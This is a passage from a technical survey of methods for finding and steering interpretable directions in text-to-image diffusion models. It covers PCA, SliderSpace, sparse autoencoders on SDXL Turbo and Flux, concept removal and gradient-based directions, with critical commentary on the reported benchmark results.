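However, a random direction is an easy baseline to beat. In a space of 32,768 dimensions, its cosine similarity with any particular axis is typically about 0.006, so it lies almost entirely along axes where real activations hardly vary. Beating it shows only that PCA finds directions to which the denoiser is sensitive. To show that PCA separates attributes, its directions would have to beat a harder baseline, such as the difference between the activations of two randomly chosen faces, which also lies where the activations vary.

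PCA also missed small changes. Smile was the only useful component confined to one region of the face, and none opened or closed the eyes. To find such edits, Haas and colleagues used the Jacobian of the denoiser for a single image, a method closer to gradient decomposition.

In models that draw churches and bedrooms, the components still changed the pictures but were harder to interpret than in models that draw faces. Haas and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, since the face photographs were aligned. Alignment probably helps because PCA treats each position in the grid separately. In aligned portraits, the mouth is always in about the same place, so a smile always affects the same numbers, whereas a church door can be anywhere in the picture.

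Directions computed from labelled pictures were entangled too. Haas and colleagues also computed directions by subtracting the average activation for pictures without an attribute from the average for pictures with it, and used CLIP to measure how much each direction changed five attributes. The direction for glasses changed the age score by 0.68 and the glasses score by 0.32. After they removed the parts that overlapped with the other four directions, the change in age fell to 0.13 and the change in glasses rose to 0.38, but the change in the score for wearing a hat also rose, from 0.14 to 0.36.

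This work studied older generators that take no prompts. Its method needs the bottleneck of a U-Net, which Flux and other diffusion transformers don't have.

### SliderSpace

*SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies PCA to a model's pictures instead of its activations. The user supplies a prompt, such as "picture of a monster", and the method looks for the main ways the model's pictures of that prompt differ.

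It first generates about 5,000 images from the prompt with different starting noise. At each denoising step, it computes the CLIP embedding of the one-step estimate of the clean image. PCA on all these embeddings gives the components v_1, v_2 and so on. The number of useful components depends on the subject, and the 50th component for "person" varied about as much as the 20th for "waterfalls".

These components are directions in CLIP's space, not in the generator's, so a user cannot simply add one to an activation. Gandikota and colleagues therefore train a small adapter for each component. The adapter changes the weights of the generator's cross-attention layers. Let φ stand for the CLIP embedding, and let Δφ_i be the embedding of the estimated image with adapter i minus the embedding without it. Training minimises

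1 − cos(Δφ_i, v_i)

The loss depends only on the angle between the component and the change the adapter makes to the image in CLIP's space, not on the size of the change. It is 0 when the change is exactly along the component and 1 when it is at right angles to it. The target v_i is the same for all starting noise and all denoising steps, so training favours adapters with a consistent effect. The components are at right angles to each other, so the adapters should have distinct effects to the extent that training succeeds.

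An adapter changes weights instead of adding a fixed vector, so it is not strictly a steering direction, but it acts much like one. A low-rank adapter replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. In the default setting the rank is one, so B is a single column b and A is a single row a. For an input x, the adapter then adds (ax)b to the layer's output. The vector b is fixed, but its strength ax depends on the input and can differ for every word or image position. The user scales the whole adapter up or down like a slider.

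Finding 64 sliders took about 65 minutes on one A100 GPU. Skierś and colleagues point out that each slider is trained separately, so the computation required rises with the number of directions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled the sliders by comparing images with and without each one, and some of the labels were doubtful. For the prompt "scientist", it labeled one slider "Black Lab Technician", although the images did not clearly show a technician rather than a scientist.

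#### Exploring a concept

The first tests used SDXL-DMD. For each of six subjects, including "monster", "dog" and "Van Gogh", Gandikota and colleagues generated 2,500 images, each with three sliders chosen at random from 32. These images were more varied than SDXL-DMD's own, as measured by DreamSim, and had similar CLIP scores, which means they matched the prompts about as well. Gandikota and colleagues report a 40% gain in variety on their project page.

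For this test and the next one, the sliders were trained on images from the full SDXL model, the teacher of the distilled SDXL-DMD. Part of the gain in variety over SDXL-DMD therefore came from the teacher. But people also rated the grids of slider images as more diverse than SDXL's in 65.3% of comparisons, which the teacher's variety alone would not explain.

#### Finding art styles

For the prompt "artwork in the style of a famous artist", they trained 64 sliders and asked how much of SDXL's knowledge of art these covered. As a reference, they used images made with the names of 4,388 artists whose styles SDXL can imitate, a list that a community of users had compiled by hand. They then computed the FID between this reference set and the images from each method:

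| Method | FID |
|---|---|
| SliderSpace, three random sliders per image | 19.12 |
| Concept Sliders, 64 sliders for styles chosen in advance | 32.86 |
| Prompts with 4,388 style names written by language models | 38.84 |
| One generic prompt | 76.08 |

Ten SliderSpace directions were enough to match the 64 Concept Sliders, and the gains levelled off at about 40 directions. A broader spread of styles scores better in this comparison, but the score does not show which styles are missing. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that the sliders do not correspond one to one with real artists, so someone who wants a particular artist's style may not find it.

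They also asked people to compare pairs of grids of nine images. The figures below are the percentages of comparisons SliderSpace won, where 50% means no preference.

| SliderSpace compared with | More diverse | More useful |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts: SDXL-DMD | 72.4% | 66.0% |
| Concepts: SDXL-DMD with prompts expanded by a language model | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Concepts: SDXL | 65.3% | 61.2% |
| Art: prompts with real artists' names | 54% | 63% |
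| Art: prompts with style names written by a language model | 73% | 67% |
| Art: one generic prompt | 87% | 88% |

Perhaps the most impressive result is that sliders nobody had named in advance produced grids of images about as diverse as those from a list of thousands of real artists' names.

#### Restoring variety to a distilled model

The last application was reducing mode collapse. Gandikota and colleagues trained 64 general-purpose sliders on images that SDXL-DMD generated from 8,000 prompts in the COCO collection of captioned photographs. A language model had added detail to these prompts. They then generated images for all 30,000 COCO prompts in their test set with random sliders switched on. The FID fell from 15.52 for plain SDXL-DMD to 12.12, closing 89% of the gap to its teacher, SDXL, which scored 11.72. The CLIP score rose slightly, from 28.92 to 29.13, so the sliders did not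 weaken the match with the prompts.

This figure is harder to interpret because FID reflects image quality as well as variety, and part of the improvement could come from better-looking pictures. Some of the variety in the sliders' training data also came from the language model's expanded prompts. The 8,000 training prompts were among the 30,000 test prompts, which probably matters little for sliders this general, but separate prompts would have been a cleaner test.

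### Does CLIP organise variation as the generator does?

Skierś and colleagues object to SliderSpace's reliance on CLIP. They argue that an outside model groups variations in its own way, so its groupings may omit some variations the generator can produce and include others it cannot.

As evidence, they moved in a straight line from the text embedding of "Person" to that of "Old person" and had SDXL generate an image at each point from the same starting noise. The pictures changed smoothly, but their CLIP embeddings followed a strongly curved path. They then measured 700 such paths between different concepts. The average straightness, which is the distance between a path's ends divided by its total length, was 0.17. The average cosine similarity between one step and the next was −0.47. Both values would be 1 for a straight path.

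These numbers show that equal steps in the text embedding are not equal steps in CLIP's space. Directions that are perpendicular or evenly spaced in one may not be in the other. But the numbers do not show that the paths are smooth curves. A semicircle has a straightness of 0.64, and when it is divided into ten steps, each turns only 18 degrees from the last, a cosine of 0.95. A cosine of −0.47 means that each step tends to undo part of the previous one.

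Random jitter produces this pattern. If each point is a fixed centre plus independent noise, the steps are e_2 − e_1, e_3 − e_2, and so on, so consecutive steps share a noise term with opposite signs. If the noise has total variance σ², the expected dot product of two consecutive steps is −σ² and the expected squared length of each is 2σ², which gives a cosine of about −0.5. The measured value is very close to this.

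The jitter may hide some steady movement. If the path also advances by a distance m in a constant direction at every step, the cosine becomes (m² − σ²) / (m² + 2σ²), which equals −0.47 when m is about 0.2σ. A straight path with that much jitter would also have a straightness of about 0.17 if it had ten or eleven steps. Skierś and colleagues do not give the number of steps, and straightness depends heavily on it, because every extra step of jitter lengthens the path without moving its end further away. Their two measurements are therefore compatible with a path that is straight on average.

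The source of the jitter is also uncertain. CLIP may be highly sensitive to details that a person would ignore, which would support the objection. Or SDXL may change incidental details from one image to the next, in which case the jitter reflects real changes in the images. Skierś and colleagues call the transition from "Person" to "Old person" smooth, but the 700 paths connect many other concepts. Zhang and Schomaker found that pictures from their text-to-image GAN did not always change smoothly between two words. Halfway between two colour words, for example, the model could draw a bird with patches of both colours. Measuring SDXL's image sequences with a second image encoder would help distinguish the two explanations.

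SliderSpace trains each adapter on the change that the adapter causes in CLIP's space. It never moves along the text embedding, so it doesn't need a straight path there to be straight in CLIP's space. It also trains over many images, so jitter in individual embeddings tends to average out. The components come from images that a generator made, which weakens the claim that CLIP suggests variations the generator can't produce. That claim is stronger when the images come from SDXL and SDXL-DMD has to reproduce the variation.

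The stronger part of the objection is that CLIP leaves some attributes out. PCA ranks components by their variance in CLIP's space, so an attribute that barely affects the embedding will rank low or disappear, as glasses did in SeFa. The choice of encoder did matter in experiments. With FaceNet, a face-recognition network, the sliders for "person" included ones for glasses, long hair and wrinkles. These sliders also worked for "police" and "athlete" and, to some extent, for "dog". DINO-v2, a vision model trained without captions, gave similar overall diversity and prompt match to CLIP, but each encoder did better on some concepts. Gandikota and colleagues accept that an encoder's biases carry over to the sliders, and that some culturally specific concepts may be missing.

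There is also a good reason to use an outside encoder such as CLIP. When Gandikota and colleagues applied their training objective directly to the generator's estimated images, the sliders mostly controlled colour, texture and shape. The largest differences between a generator's images are often not the ones that people care about, and CLIP emphasises differences that captions describe.

SliderSpace's results only partly answer the objection. The measured gains in variety do not depend on CLIP alone, because FID uses a different network and human judges agreed with the automatic scores. The comparison with 4,388 artists also shows that CLIP's components cover a wide range of styles. But for subjects such as "monster" or "dog" there is no list of everything the model can draw, so the results do not show how much the sliders miss.

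*CSS* (2025) partly addresses this gap by adding clustering to SliderSpace to explore under-represented concepts. Skierś and colleagues drop the outside encoder and compare their gradient directions with SliderSpace as a baseline.

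## Sparse autoencoders trained on diffusion models and their encoders

Haas and colleagues ran PCA on a diffusion model's whole bottleneck grid at once, which probably explains why it worked best on aligned faces. An SAE can instead encode each grid position separately, using the same dictionary for all of them. A feature for tiger stripes is then the same vector at every position, and a user can add it to just one part of the picture. Surkov and colleagues trained SAEs this way on SDXL Turbo and compared their features with principal components, single neurons and whole activations.

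### Four blocks of SDXL Turbo

They chose where to train by switching off each of the 11 blocks that take in the prompt, one at a time, and looking at how the pictures changed. Four blocks near the middle of the U-Net mattered most: down.2.1 in the down-sampling path, mid.0 in the bottleneck, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 in the up-sampling path. Switching off down.2.1 changed the sizes, orientations and framing of objects, while switching off up.0.1 removed most of the pictures' colour and texture.

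They then ran SDXL Turbo for a single step on 1.5 million captions from the LAION-COCO collection and saved the update that each of the four blocks contributed at every position. A grid of 16 by 16 positions gives 256 vectors per picture, hence the 384 million vectors per block. None of the 5,120 features in each block's SAE died in training. With 10 features active at a time, the SAEs reproduced 74% of the variance in down.2.1's updates and 59% in mid.0's. Swapping a block's updates for these reconstructions altered the pictures slightly, so Surkov and colleagues steer by adding the decoder direction to the original update:

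h'_ij = h_ij + λ M_ij d

Here h_ij is the block's update at row i and column j of the grid, and the mask M_ij is 1 where the user has painted and 0 elsewhere. The app Surkov and colleagues built lets users paint the mask with a brush and make several successive edits to the same picture.

SDXL Turbo runs without classifier-free guidance by default, so adding the direction is enough. For SDXL, which uses guidance, the method adds the direction in the run with the prompt and subtracts it in the run without one, so that guidance amplifies the change.

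### What the features respond to

A feature is easy to use only if the pictures that activate it have something in common. To measure this, Surkov and colleagues drew ten images from the 5% that activated a feature most and averaged the CLIP similarity between them. They did the same for neurons and principal components in down.2.1:

| Directions in down.2.1 | Average similarity of the top images |
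|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.76 |
| First 50 principal components | 0.66 |
| Neurons | 0.65 |
| First 500 principal components | 0.61 |
| All principal components | 0.58 |
| For comparison: random images | 0.57 |
| For comparison: images of the same prompt | 0.89 |

The SAE features did clearly better than either alternative. They also scored 0.03 to 0.07 higher than neurons in the other three blocks. PCA's average fell towards the level of random images as later components were included, so only its top components are worth examining. But this test concerns the images that activate a direction. Surkov and colleagues did not steer with the principal components, so they did not directly compare how well PCA and SAE directions edit an image.

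For down.2.1, they also had GPT-4o caption each feature after looking at images that activated it to different degrees. The captions include "Spectator Seating in Sporting Venues" and "Yarn and Knitting Textiles". To check that each feature also produces what its caption describes, they ran the model on an empty prompt and replaced the block's whole update with that one feature. The CLIP similarity between the resulting images and the captions was 0.19, compared with 0.21 for the images that most activated the feature, 0.12 for random images and 0.25 for images generated from the captions. Adding a feature therefore produces nearly the same content that activates it, at least in this block. In the other blocks, the effects were too subtle for GPT-4o to write satisfactory captions.

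The features were less reliable as detectors. For each feature, Surkov and colleagues took the 100 prompts whose wording was closest to its caption and generated a picture from each. The feature was active in at least one part of the image in 60% of these pictures, compared with 6% for random prompts. They suggest that the feature may have been inactive in the other 40% because the captions were imprecise or the pictures didn't follow the prompts. Feature absorption could also explain this.

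### Editing pictures with RIEBench

RIEBench, a benchmark by Surkov and colleagues, measures how well features transfer a visual attribute from one picture to another. Each example has two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and "a cute little pig with big eyes". SDXL Turbo draws both from the same starting noise, and a segmentation model, Grounded SAM2, marks the bunny in one picture and the pig in the other. SDXL Turbo then draws the bunny prompt again while the program adds features typical of the pig and subtracts features typical of the bunny. The result is a blend of the two animals.

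To choose the features, the program averages each feature's activation inside the two masks. Let a_i be the average for feature i in the picture that supplies the attribute (the pig) and b_i the average in the picture to be edited (the bunny). The feature's score is

r_i = a_i / Σ_j a_j − b_i / Σ_j b_j

Each feature's score is its share of all activation in the first mask minus its share in the second. Suppose activations total 100 in the pig and 80 in the bunny. A snout feature with 8 in the pig and 0.8 in the bunny scores 0.08 − 0.01 = 0.07, so it ranks high. A fur feature with 10 in the pig and 8 in the bunny scores 0.10 − 0.10 = 0, so the program does not change it, even though its raw activation differs. A feature for long ears with 0 in the pig and 12 in the bunny scores −0.15 and is a candidate for subtraction. Every decoder direction has length 1, so the scores are comparable across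 blocks and all 20,480 features go into one ranking.

The prompts come from PIEBench, an older collection for testing image editors, and cover nine kinds of edit. Surkov and colleagues took the first 50 examples of each kind and kept the 296, out of 450, in which both pictures showed the relevant content and the masks covered it correctly. They varied the number of features and the steering strength, and measured each result's LPIPS distance from the original picture and its CLIP similarity to the prompt that describes the edit. A good method raises CLIP similarity a lot while keeping LPIPS distance small.

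They compared the SAE features with two baselines. The first transfers individual neurons (each block has 51,200) using a similar ranking. The second, dense steering, doesn't use the dictionary. It adds the blocks' whole updates from inside the pig mask and subtracts those from inside the bunny mask.

At a given LPIPS distance, SAE features reached a higher CLIP similarity than both baselines in every category except deleting objects. Deletion edits often failed because the object reappeared elsewhere in the picture, as the laptop did in one example where the prompt describes a lion in a suit at a table with a laptop. The edited run still uses that prompt, so the model probably drew the laptop where the mask didn't reach.

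Dense steering was also highly effective, which is unsurprising because the SAE edit approaches the dense edit as the program transfers more features at a strength of 1. When it transfers all of them, the two edits differ only by the SAE's reconstruction error. The SAE is therefore most useful for partial edits, such as when a user wants the pig's snout but nothing else about the pig.

Two choices in the benchmark favour the SAEs somewhat. The benchmarked SAEs allowed 160 active features per position, compared with 10 for most of the example pictures, so they reconstruct more accurately but are much less sparse. The ranking also needs a second picture that already shows the desired attribute, so a user who wants stripes and has no such picture still has to search the dictionary.

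### What each block contributes

RIEBench also shows where in the network an attribute is easiest to change, because the program records which block each selected feature comes from. For edits to colour, material, background and style, most features came from up.0.1. For the other categories, such as changes to objects, poses and expressions, up.0.0 supplied more than any other block. Few features came from the bottleneck, mid.0, in any category.

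Few selected features came from down.2.1, which surprised Surkov and colleagues because its features had strong effects when the team steered with them by hand. The benchmark's design may explain this. Both pictures start from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, so they tend to share a composition. Features that set the composition therefore take up similar shares of the activation in both masks and score close to zero.

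Other measurements support this division of labour among the blocks. When Surkov and colleagues activated up.0.1 features on an empty prompt, the pictures looked like plain textures. Their average CLIP similarity to the word "texture" was 0.20, compared with 0.18 for a set of real texture photographs. Regions that activated an up.0.1 feature also had more uniform colours than regions that activated features in the other blocks. The mid.0 features are harder to describe, and several respond more to a position, such as the left part of an animal's face or the image border, than to a kind of object. SDXL Turbo receives no explicit information about position, yet a linear classifier could predict the row and column from the activations with at least 95% accuracy in all four blocks.

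From this evidence, Surkov and colleagues tentatively propose that down.2.1 sets the overall composition, mid.0 encodes something more abstract, up.0.0 adds local detail, and up.0.1 fills in colour, texture and style. SDXL users already knew down.2.1 and up.0.1 as the "composition" and "style" blocks. However, these roles overlap. In their conference slides, the researchers describe down.2.1 as the block for changing style or adding objects.

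The paper's measurements don't settle how local the effects are, because it reports them inconsistently. For up.0.0 and up.0.1, pixels on one side of the boundary of a feature's active region changed two to five times as much as pixels on the other. According to the text, the larger change was inside the region, but according to the table's caption, it was outside. The example pictures are consistent with the text, since texture edits with up.0.1 leave the rest of the image nearly untouched.

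### From one step to many

All of these SAEs were trained only on one-step images. Surkov and colleagues then applied them, without further training, to SDXL Turbo's four-step process and to 20 steps of SDXL. The explained variance stayed high throughout both processes, and the set of active features settled quickly and changed little between steps. Adding decoder directions changed SDXL's images in the expected way. Training therefore takes much less computation, because a single step per prompt supplies all the vectors.

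A feature can stay active throughout a run but be more useful at some steps than at others. Surkov and colleagues saw signs of this in SDXL, where up.0.1's directions began to work later in the run than down.2.1's. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied the timing directly in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older model that takes 50 steps. They trained separate SAEs for the first, middle and last steps.

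They also labelled the features without a language model. Image-recognition tools outlined and named the objects in 40,000 generated pictures, and a feature received an object's name if the region where it was active matched the object's outline with an intersection over union (IoU) that met a threshold of 0.5. IoU is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover.

Tinaz and colleagues used these labels to predict where each object in the prompt would end up, by finding positions whose most active features had names close in meaning to the object's. Predictions from bottleneck activations at the first step had an average IoU of about 0.26 with the finished picture. This is a rough match, since two regions of equal size with that score share about 41% of their area, but the model's own estimate of the clean image showed nothing recognisable at that point. Accuracy levelled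 off by the middle of the run, when the layout was mostly final.

To test whether the features cause the layout, they tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture by adding the object's decoder directions there and subtracting them elsewhere. In a separate experiment, they added the direction for a style or scene (cartoon, painting, or sea and sand) at every position. They counted a style edit as a success if the picture's CLIP similarity to the target concept rose at all.

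| Steps edited | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edit succeeded | LPIPS change from the style edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

An object would land in the target quarter of the picture 25% of the time by chance, so moving an object worked only in the early steps. Style edits in the early steps rearranged the picture without giving it the style, and those in the late steps changed only small textures. The 69% and 78% success rates are less impressive than they look, because an edit with a random effect would raise the similarity about half the time. The average gain in CLIP similarity was 0.021 in the middle steps and no more than 0.007 in the early or late steps.

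The contrast between stages is less clear than the table suggests, for two reasons. Tinaz and colleagues used a steering strength of 4,000 for the early layout edits and 400 for the middle ones, though even at 400 the middle edits distorted the pictures. Because each stage had its own SAE, they also matched the cartoon feature from the middle steps to the early feature with the most similar label, and the match may be poor. Even so, the pattern agrees with the runs of Stable Diffusion 3.5 described earlier, in which the first steps settled the composition and later steps refined texture and colour.

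Training a separate SAE for every stage has the further drawback that a user has to find each feature again at each stage. *TIDE* offers a compromise for diffusion transformers. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, keep one SAE per layer for all noise levels but first adjust each activation x for the noise level:

x_mod = x · (1 + scale) + shift

The scale and shift depend on the denoising step, and their starting values come from a similar adjustment inside the image model. They compensate for changes in the typical size and average of the activations during denoising. On the model PixArt, the adjustment cut the SAE's reconstruction error on new data by 17 to 19% but had little effect on the angle between the original and reconstructed vectors. Training on a random sixteenth of the positions from each picture, which requires no change to the SAE itself, improved that angle more,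 raising the cosine similarity from 0.935 to 0.962.

Huang and colleagues' SAEs reconstruct very accurately, but they may not be very sparse. The largest dictionary has 73,728 features, so at the stated sparsity of 5%, about 3,700 would be active per vector. With that many active features, a close reconstruction is weak evidence that any one of them has a clear meaning. The evidence for editing is a set of example pictures, such as a boy who grows older and a building that loses its Rococo ornament. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their edits do not yet match the best specialised methods.

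### Flux and its uneven activations

Surkov and colleagues also trained an SAE on Flux-schnell, the fast version of Flux. They used layer 18, which had unusually large activations and strongly influenced the picture in every exploratory test. They trained a dictionary of 12,288 features on about 410 million vectors, taken from a tenth of the positions in each picture for a million prompts. To steer, they add a feature's decoder direction to the output of every layer from 18 onwards. Directions learned from one-step generation also worked when Flux-schnell ran for four steps and when the slower Flux-dev ran for 25, though Surkov and colleagues show this only with selected pictures.

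In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Flux-schnell in the usual way. More than 99% of the features died, with or without the auxiliary loss for dead features, a problem that hadn't arisen with SDXL Turbo. The Flux-schnell SAEs still explained over 60% of the variance.

This happens because a few dozen principal components account for most of the variance in Flux's activations, so an SAE can reach a low reconstruction loss by fitting those and ignoring the rest. If one axis has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 1, an SAE that misses the smaller axis leaves only about 1% of the variance unexplained, but it has no feature for any attribute that lies along that axis.

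Shabalin and colleagues fixed this with PCA whitening. They subtracted the mean from the activations, rotated them onto their principal components and divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that every axis had the same variance. They then trained the SAE on the whitened activations and converted its output back to the original scale. With whitening, fewer than 30% of the features died. Rescaling the original coordinates without rotating them worked about as well, because the high-variance directions happened to line up with individual coordinates. They used PCA here to prepare activations for the SAE, not to find steering directions.

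They also tested inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA), a faster way to build a dictionary that uses no encoder or gradient training. For each activation vector in a stream, the algorithm searches for a combination of a few existing dictionary entries that approximates it. If the error exceeds a threshold, it adds that activation to the dictionary. Building a dictionary takes minutes, and every entry traces back to a particular position in a particular picture.

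Shabalin and colleagues found that ITDA generally reconstructed better than SAEs of similar dictionary size. To compare interpretability, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash describe what a feature's top images had in common, then judge whether each of a set of new images fitted the description. SAE and ITDA features scored about equally well, and both beat most individual neurons, although a few neurons scored exceptionally high. The researchers also inspected the features and noticed a difference not reflected in the scores. ITDA entries mostly represented general properties such as colours, textures and regions, while SAE features more often represented objects such as hats and faces, which makes SAEs better suited to adding a particular object to an image.

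Shabalin and colleagues steered Flux by adding an SAE direction to a rectangle of the picture. This usually produced the content that activated the feature, but only if the prompt was already related to it. An anime-style direction changed the result for "A cartoon" but had no effect on "A person". Subtracting a direction could remove only small details. Adding a direction at all seven denoising steps caused visible artefacts, so they added it only at the first five.

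By contrast, the tiger direction in SDXL affected an unrelated picture, putting stripes on a pirate's face. Some of the difference may come from the method, since Surkov and colleagues add their Flux directions at every layer from 18 onwards and Shabalin and colleagues add theirs at only one. The layer matters as well, because features in SDXL Turbo's up.0.0 also had an effect only in a suitable context. Shabalin and colleagues suggest that a direction in a late layer has little effect unless earlier layers have already prepared a related picture.

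### Removing a concept

Negative steering can be used to stop a model from drawing something. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) did this with a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 supplied by UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark that tests the removal of 50 styles and 20 objects. They trained two SAEs, one on the block that worked best for styles and one on the block that worked best for objects. Unlike Tinaz and colleagues, they trained each SAE on activations from all 50 denoising steps at once.

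They find the features for a concept with the score that RIEBench later adapted. Here they calculate it separately at each denoising step, comparing pictures from prompts with and without the concept. Few features score high. For objects, the method selected 1.9 features on average, and a simple classifier could identify the object from those alone at most of the steps.

During generation, the SAE encodes each activation, and the program multiplies the selected features by a negative number wherever they are more active than average. This pushes the activation away from the concept, whereas setting the features to zero would only remove the concept's contribution. The decoder then rebuilds the activation, and the program adds back the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct so that its loss does not damage the picture.

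A classifier measured how often the unwanted concept was gone, how often other concepts of the same kind survived, and how often concepts of the other kind survived. When removing styles, SAeUron scored 96.8%, 98.7% and 98.1%, for an average of 97.9% against 91.2% for the best competing method. When removing objects, it scored 84.2%, 90.1% and 76.8%, and its average of 83.7% was second to SalUn's 94.3%. The classifier therefore recognised the requested style in only about three out of four pictures after an object was removed, which is a considerable off-target change for an intervention on about two features.

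SAeUron held up well against deliberate attacks. When Cywiński and Deja used an algorithm to search for odd prompt prefixes that would bring back a removed concept, its success rate hardly fell, while those of most competing methods fell sharply. Those methods change the model's weights or the prompt's representation, whereas SAeUron filters the activations inside the U-Net, whatever wording led to them. It also removed six styles in sequence with little damage to the rest. Generation takes about 10% longer with SAeUron.

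These results come from favourable conditions. The 81,600 training prompts differ from the test prompts but name the same 20 objects and 50 styles, so the dictionary was likely to include each one. SAeUron succeeded with some concepts missing from the SAE's training data, but was less accurate on them overall. Training the SAE requires no labels, but selecting features requires labelled prompts.

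*SAEmnesia* (2025) argues that unsupervised training can spread one concept over several features, which makes the concept slower to remove because someone has to search for the right group of features and the right strength. It instead uses concept labels during training to tie each concept to one feature, and reports that this cut the search over settings by 96.67% compared with the earlier SAE method. However, someone must name every concept in advance, and the SAE no longer discovers attributes that nobody thought to list.

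### SAEs on CLIP and on text encoders

SAEs can also be trained outside the denoiser. Some image generators, including Kandinsky, can generate an image from the CLIP embedding of another image. Daujotas (2024), in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, trained an SAE on these embeddings, changed the activations of individual features and used Kandinsky to generate images from the edited embeddings. Surkov and colleagues describe the edits as interpretable but point out that their own SAEs allow finer control. A CLIP embedding is a single vector for the whole image, so a direction for stripes affects the whole scene and can't be masked to one position.

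Text encoders are another convenient place to train an SAE, since every text-to-image model has one and its output is small. Concept Steerers, by Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), uses an SAE trained on text embeddings to find directions for concepts, then adds or removes them before the embeddings reach the denoiser. They applied it to SDXL Turbo and Flux-dev. Shabalin and colleagues report that it controlled the pictures as well as or better than methods that don't use steering, even under attack. *SAEmnesia* argues, however, that an attack can exploit representations deeper in the model, which a change to the text embedding doesn't reach. Shabalin and colleagues also caution that features of the text encoder are less likely to correspond to the concepts that the image network itself uses.

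*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applies an SAE to Stable Diffusion's text encoder, with each token's embedding as a separate training vector. To steer with guidance, the method pushes the prompt's embeddings towards the chosen feature and the embeddings for the run without a prompt away from it. The same arrangement worked best for the tiger direction in SDXL, where it was applied in the U-Net.

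Editing individual tokens also allows some of the selectivity that a CLIP image embedding lacks. *SAEdit* (2025) shifts the embedding of a single token along an SAE direction, so a user can gradually strengthen an attribute of one person in a scene. The image model is unchanged, and the same directions can be used with other models that share the encoder. The token replaces the painted mask but is less exact, because its embedding also carries information about the words around it.

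An SAE trained on text embeddings can only learn how prompts differ. It cannot capture the variation among images generated from the same prompt, so Skierś and colleagues train their SAEs on gradients.

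## Directions from gradients between images of the same prompt

PCA and SAEs need vectors that vary, but a fixed prompt always has the same text embedding. ELROND, a method by Skierś and colleagues, therefore starts from the images generated from the prompt. For a prompt such as "A picture of a monster", it calculates how the embedding of the word "monster" would have to change for the model to draw another of the monsters it generates from that prompt.

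The denoiser's activations do vary from one monster to the next, because the starting noise varies, so PCA could also work on them. But with the text embedding, a user can steer one word of the prompt and leave the others alone, as in *SAEdit*.

### Collecting the gradients

For one concept, the procedure has six steps:

1. Generate a large set of pictures from a plain prompt such as "A picture of a monster", each from different starting noise.
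2. Pick two of them at random, i and j, and add noise to the compressed version of picture i.
3. Run the denoiser once on the noisy version, with the prompt, and calculate the one-step estimate of the clean image, ẑ_0.
4. Measure the squared distance between this estimate and picture j, ‖ẑ_0 − z_j‖².
5. Backpropagate this loss to the embedding of the word "monster" and save the gradient g.
6. Repeat with new pairs until there are thousands of gradients, then decompose them with PCA or a TopK SAE.

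Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate a gradient, which measures how fast a loss would change if each input number changed slightly. The gradient has one entry per input number, so in SDXL each g has 2,048 entries, as many as the word's embedding. Subtracting a small multiple of g from the embedding brings the estimate closer to picture j.

Each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the denoiser, not a full run of denoising steps. Even so, when Skierś and colleagues limited ELROND to about 75 minutes on four GPUs, they could use only about 2,500 gradients. All the directions come from the same set of gradients, so finding more directions takes almost no extra computation. For the distilled model SDXL-DMD and the concepts car, cat, dog, person and monster, PCA kept between 65 and 95 components. The SAEs had between 1,425 and 1,880 live features out of 2,048, which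 is too many to inspect by hand.

### Why the gradients avoid directions that the model ignores

Let f(e) be the one-step estimate as a function of the word's embedding e, with the noisy picture, the noise level and the rest of the prompt held fixed. The Jacobian J has one row for each number in the estimate and one column for each number in the embedding. A small change δ in the embedding changes the estimate by about Jδ, so the loss against a second picture z becomes

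‖f + Jδ − z‖² ≈ ‖f − z‖² + 2(f − z)ᵀJδ

The approximation leaves out a term in the square of δ, which is negligible when δ is small. The gradient is the vector whose dot product with δ gives the change in the loss, and therefore

g = 2Jᵀ(f − z)

The difference f − z is called the residual. Now take a direction w in the embedding that the model ignores, so that Jw = 0. Its dot product with the gradient is

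wᵀg = 2(Jw)ᵀ(f − z) = 0

The gradient is orthogonal to w for any second image, so it always lies in the effective subspace, which consists of the embedding directions that change the estimate.

In a small case, the embedding has three numbers, the picture has two, and

J = [ 2, 0, 0 ; 0, 1, 0 ]

This model doubles the first number, copies the second and doesn't use the third. If the residual is (−1, −2), then Jᵀ times the residual is (−2, −2, 0), and doubling that gives g = (−4, −4, 0). The third entry of g is zero for any residual because the third number doesn't affect the output.

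In the same example, the negative gradient points in a different direction from the change that would produce the second picture. The estimate has to rise by 1 in its first number and by 2 in its second, and adding (0.5, 2, 0) to the embedding would do that. The negative gradient points along (1, 1, 0), about 31 degrees away, because the gradient gives more weight to the part of the embedding to which the model is more sensitive. ELROND's directions are therefore biased towards changes that the model makes easily.

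The argument also holds for losses other than the squared distance, because their gradients are Jᵀ times a different vector and still lie in the effective subspace. The choice of loss affects which part of the subspace the gradients cover. Skierś and colleagues tested four losses on 200 pairs of pictures. For each pair, they shifted the embedding by a single gradient, generated a picture from the first picture's noise, and measured its DreamSim distance to the second picture. The average was 0.411 for the squared distance, 0.412 for a version that first lined up the two objects, and 0.444 and 0.453 for two losses that ignore where things are in the picture.

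They conclude that the gradient depends on information in the spatial layout, so pose, position and framing count as differences between pictures, as do colour and species. The comparison doesn't include pictures generated without a gradient, so it ranks the losses but doesn't show how far a gradient moves the picture towards its target.

### Gradients at the highest noise level

Skierś and colleagues collect their gradients at the highest noise level, where the formula nearly simplifies. The noisy version of picture i then contains almost nothing of picture i, and the estimate is close to the average m of all the pictures that fit the prompt. The residual is about m − z_j, whichever picture received the noise, and J is about the same for every pair. A gradient that is meant to lead from a water monster to a stone monster really leads from the average monster to the stone one. The covariance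 matrix that PCA decomposes is then approximately

C = 4JᵀΣJ

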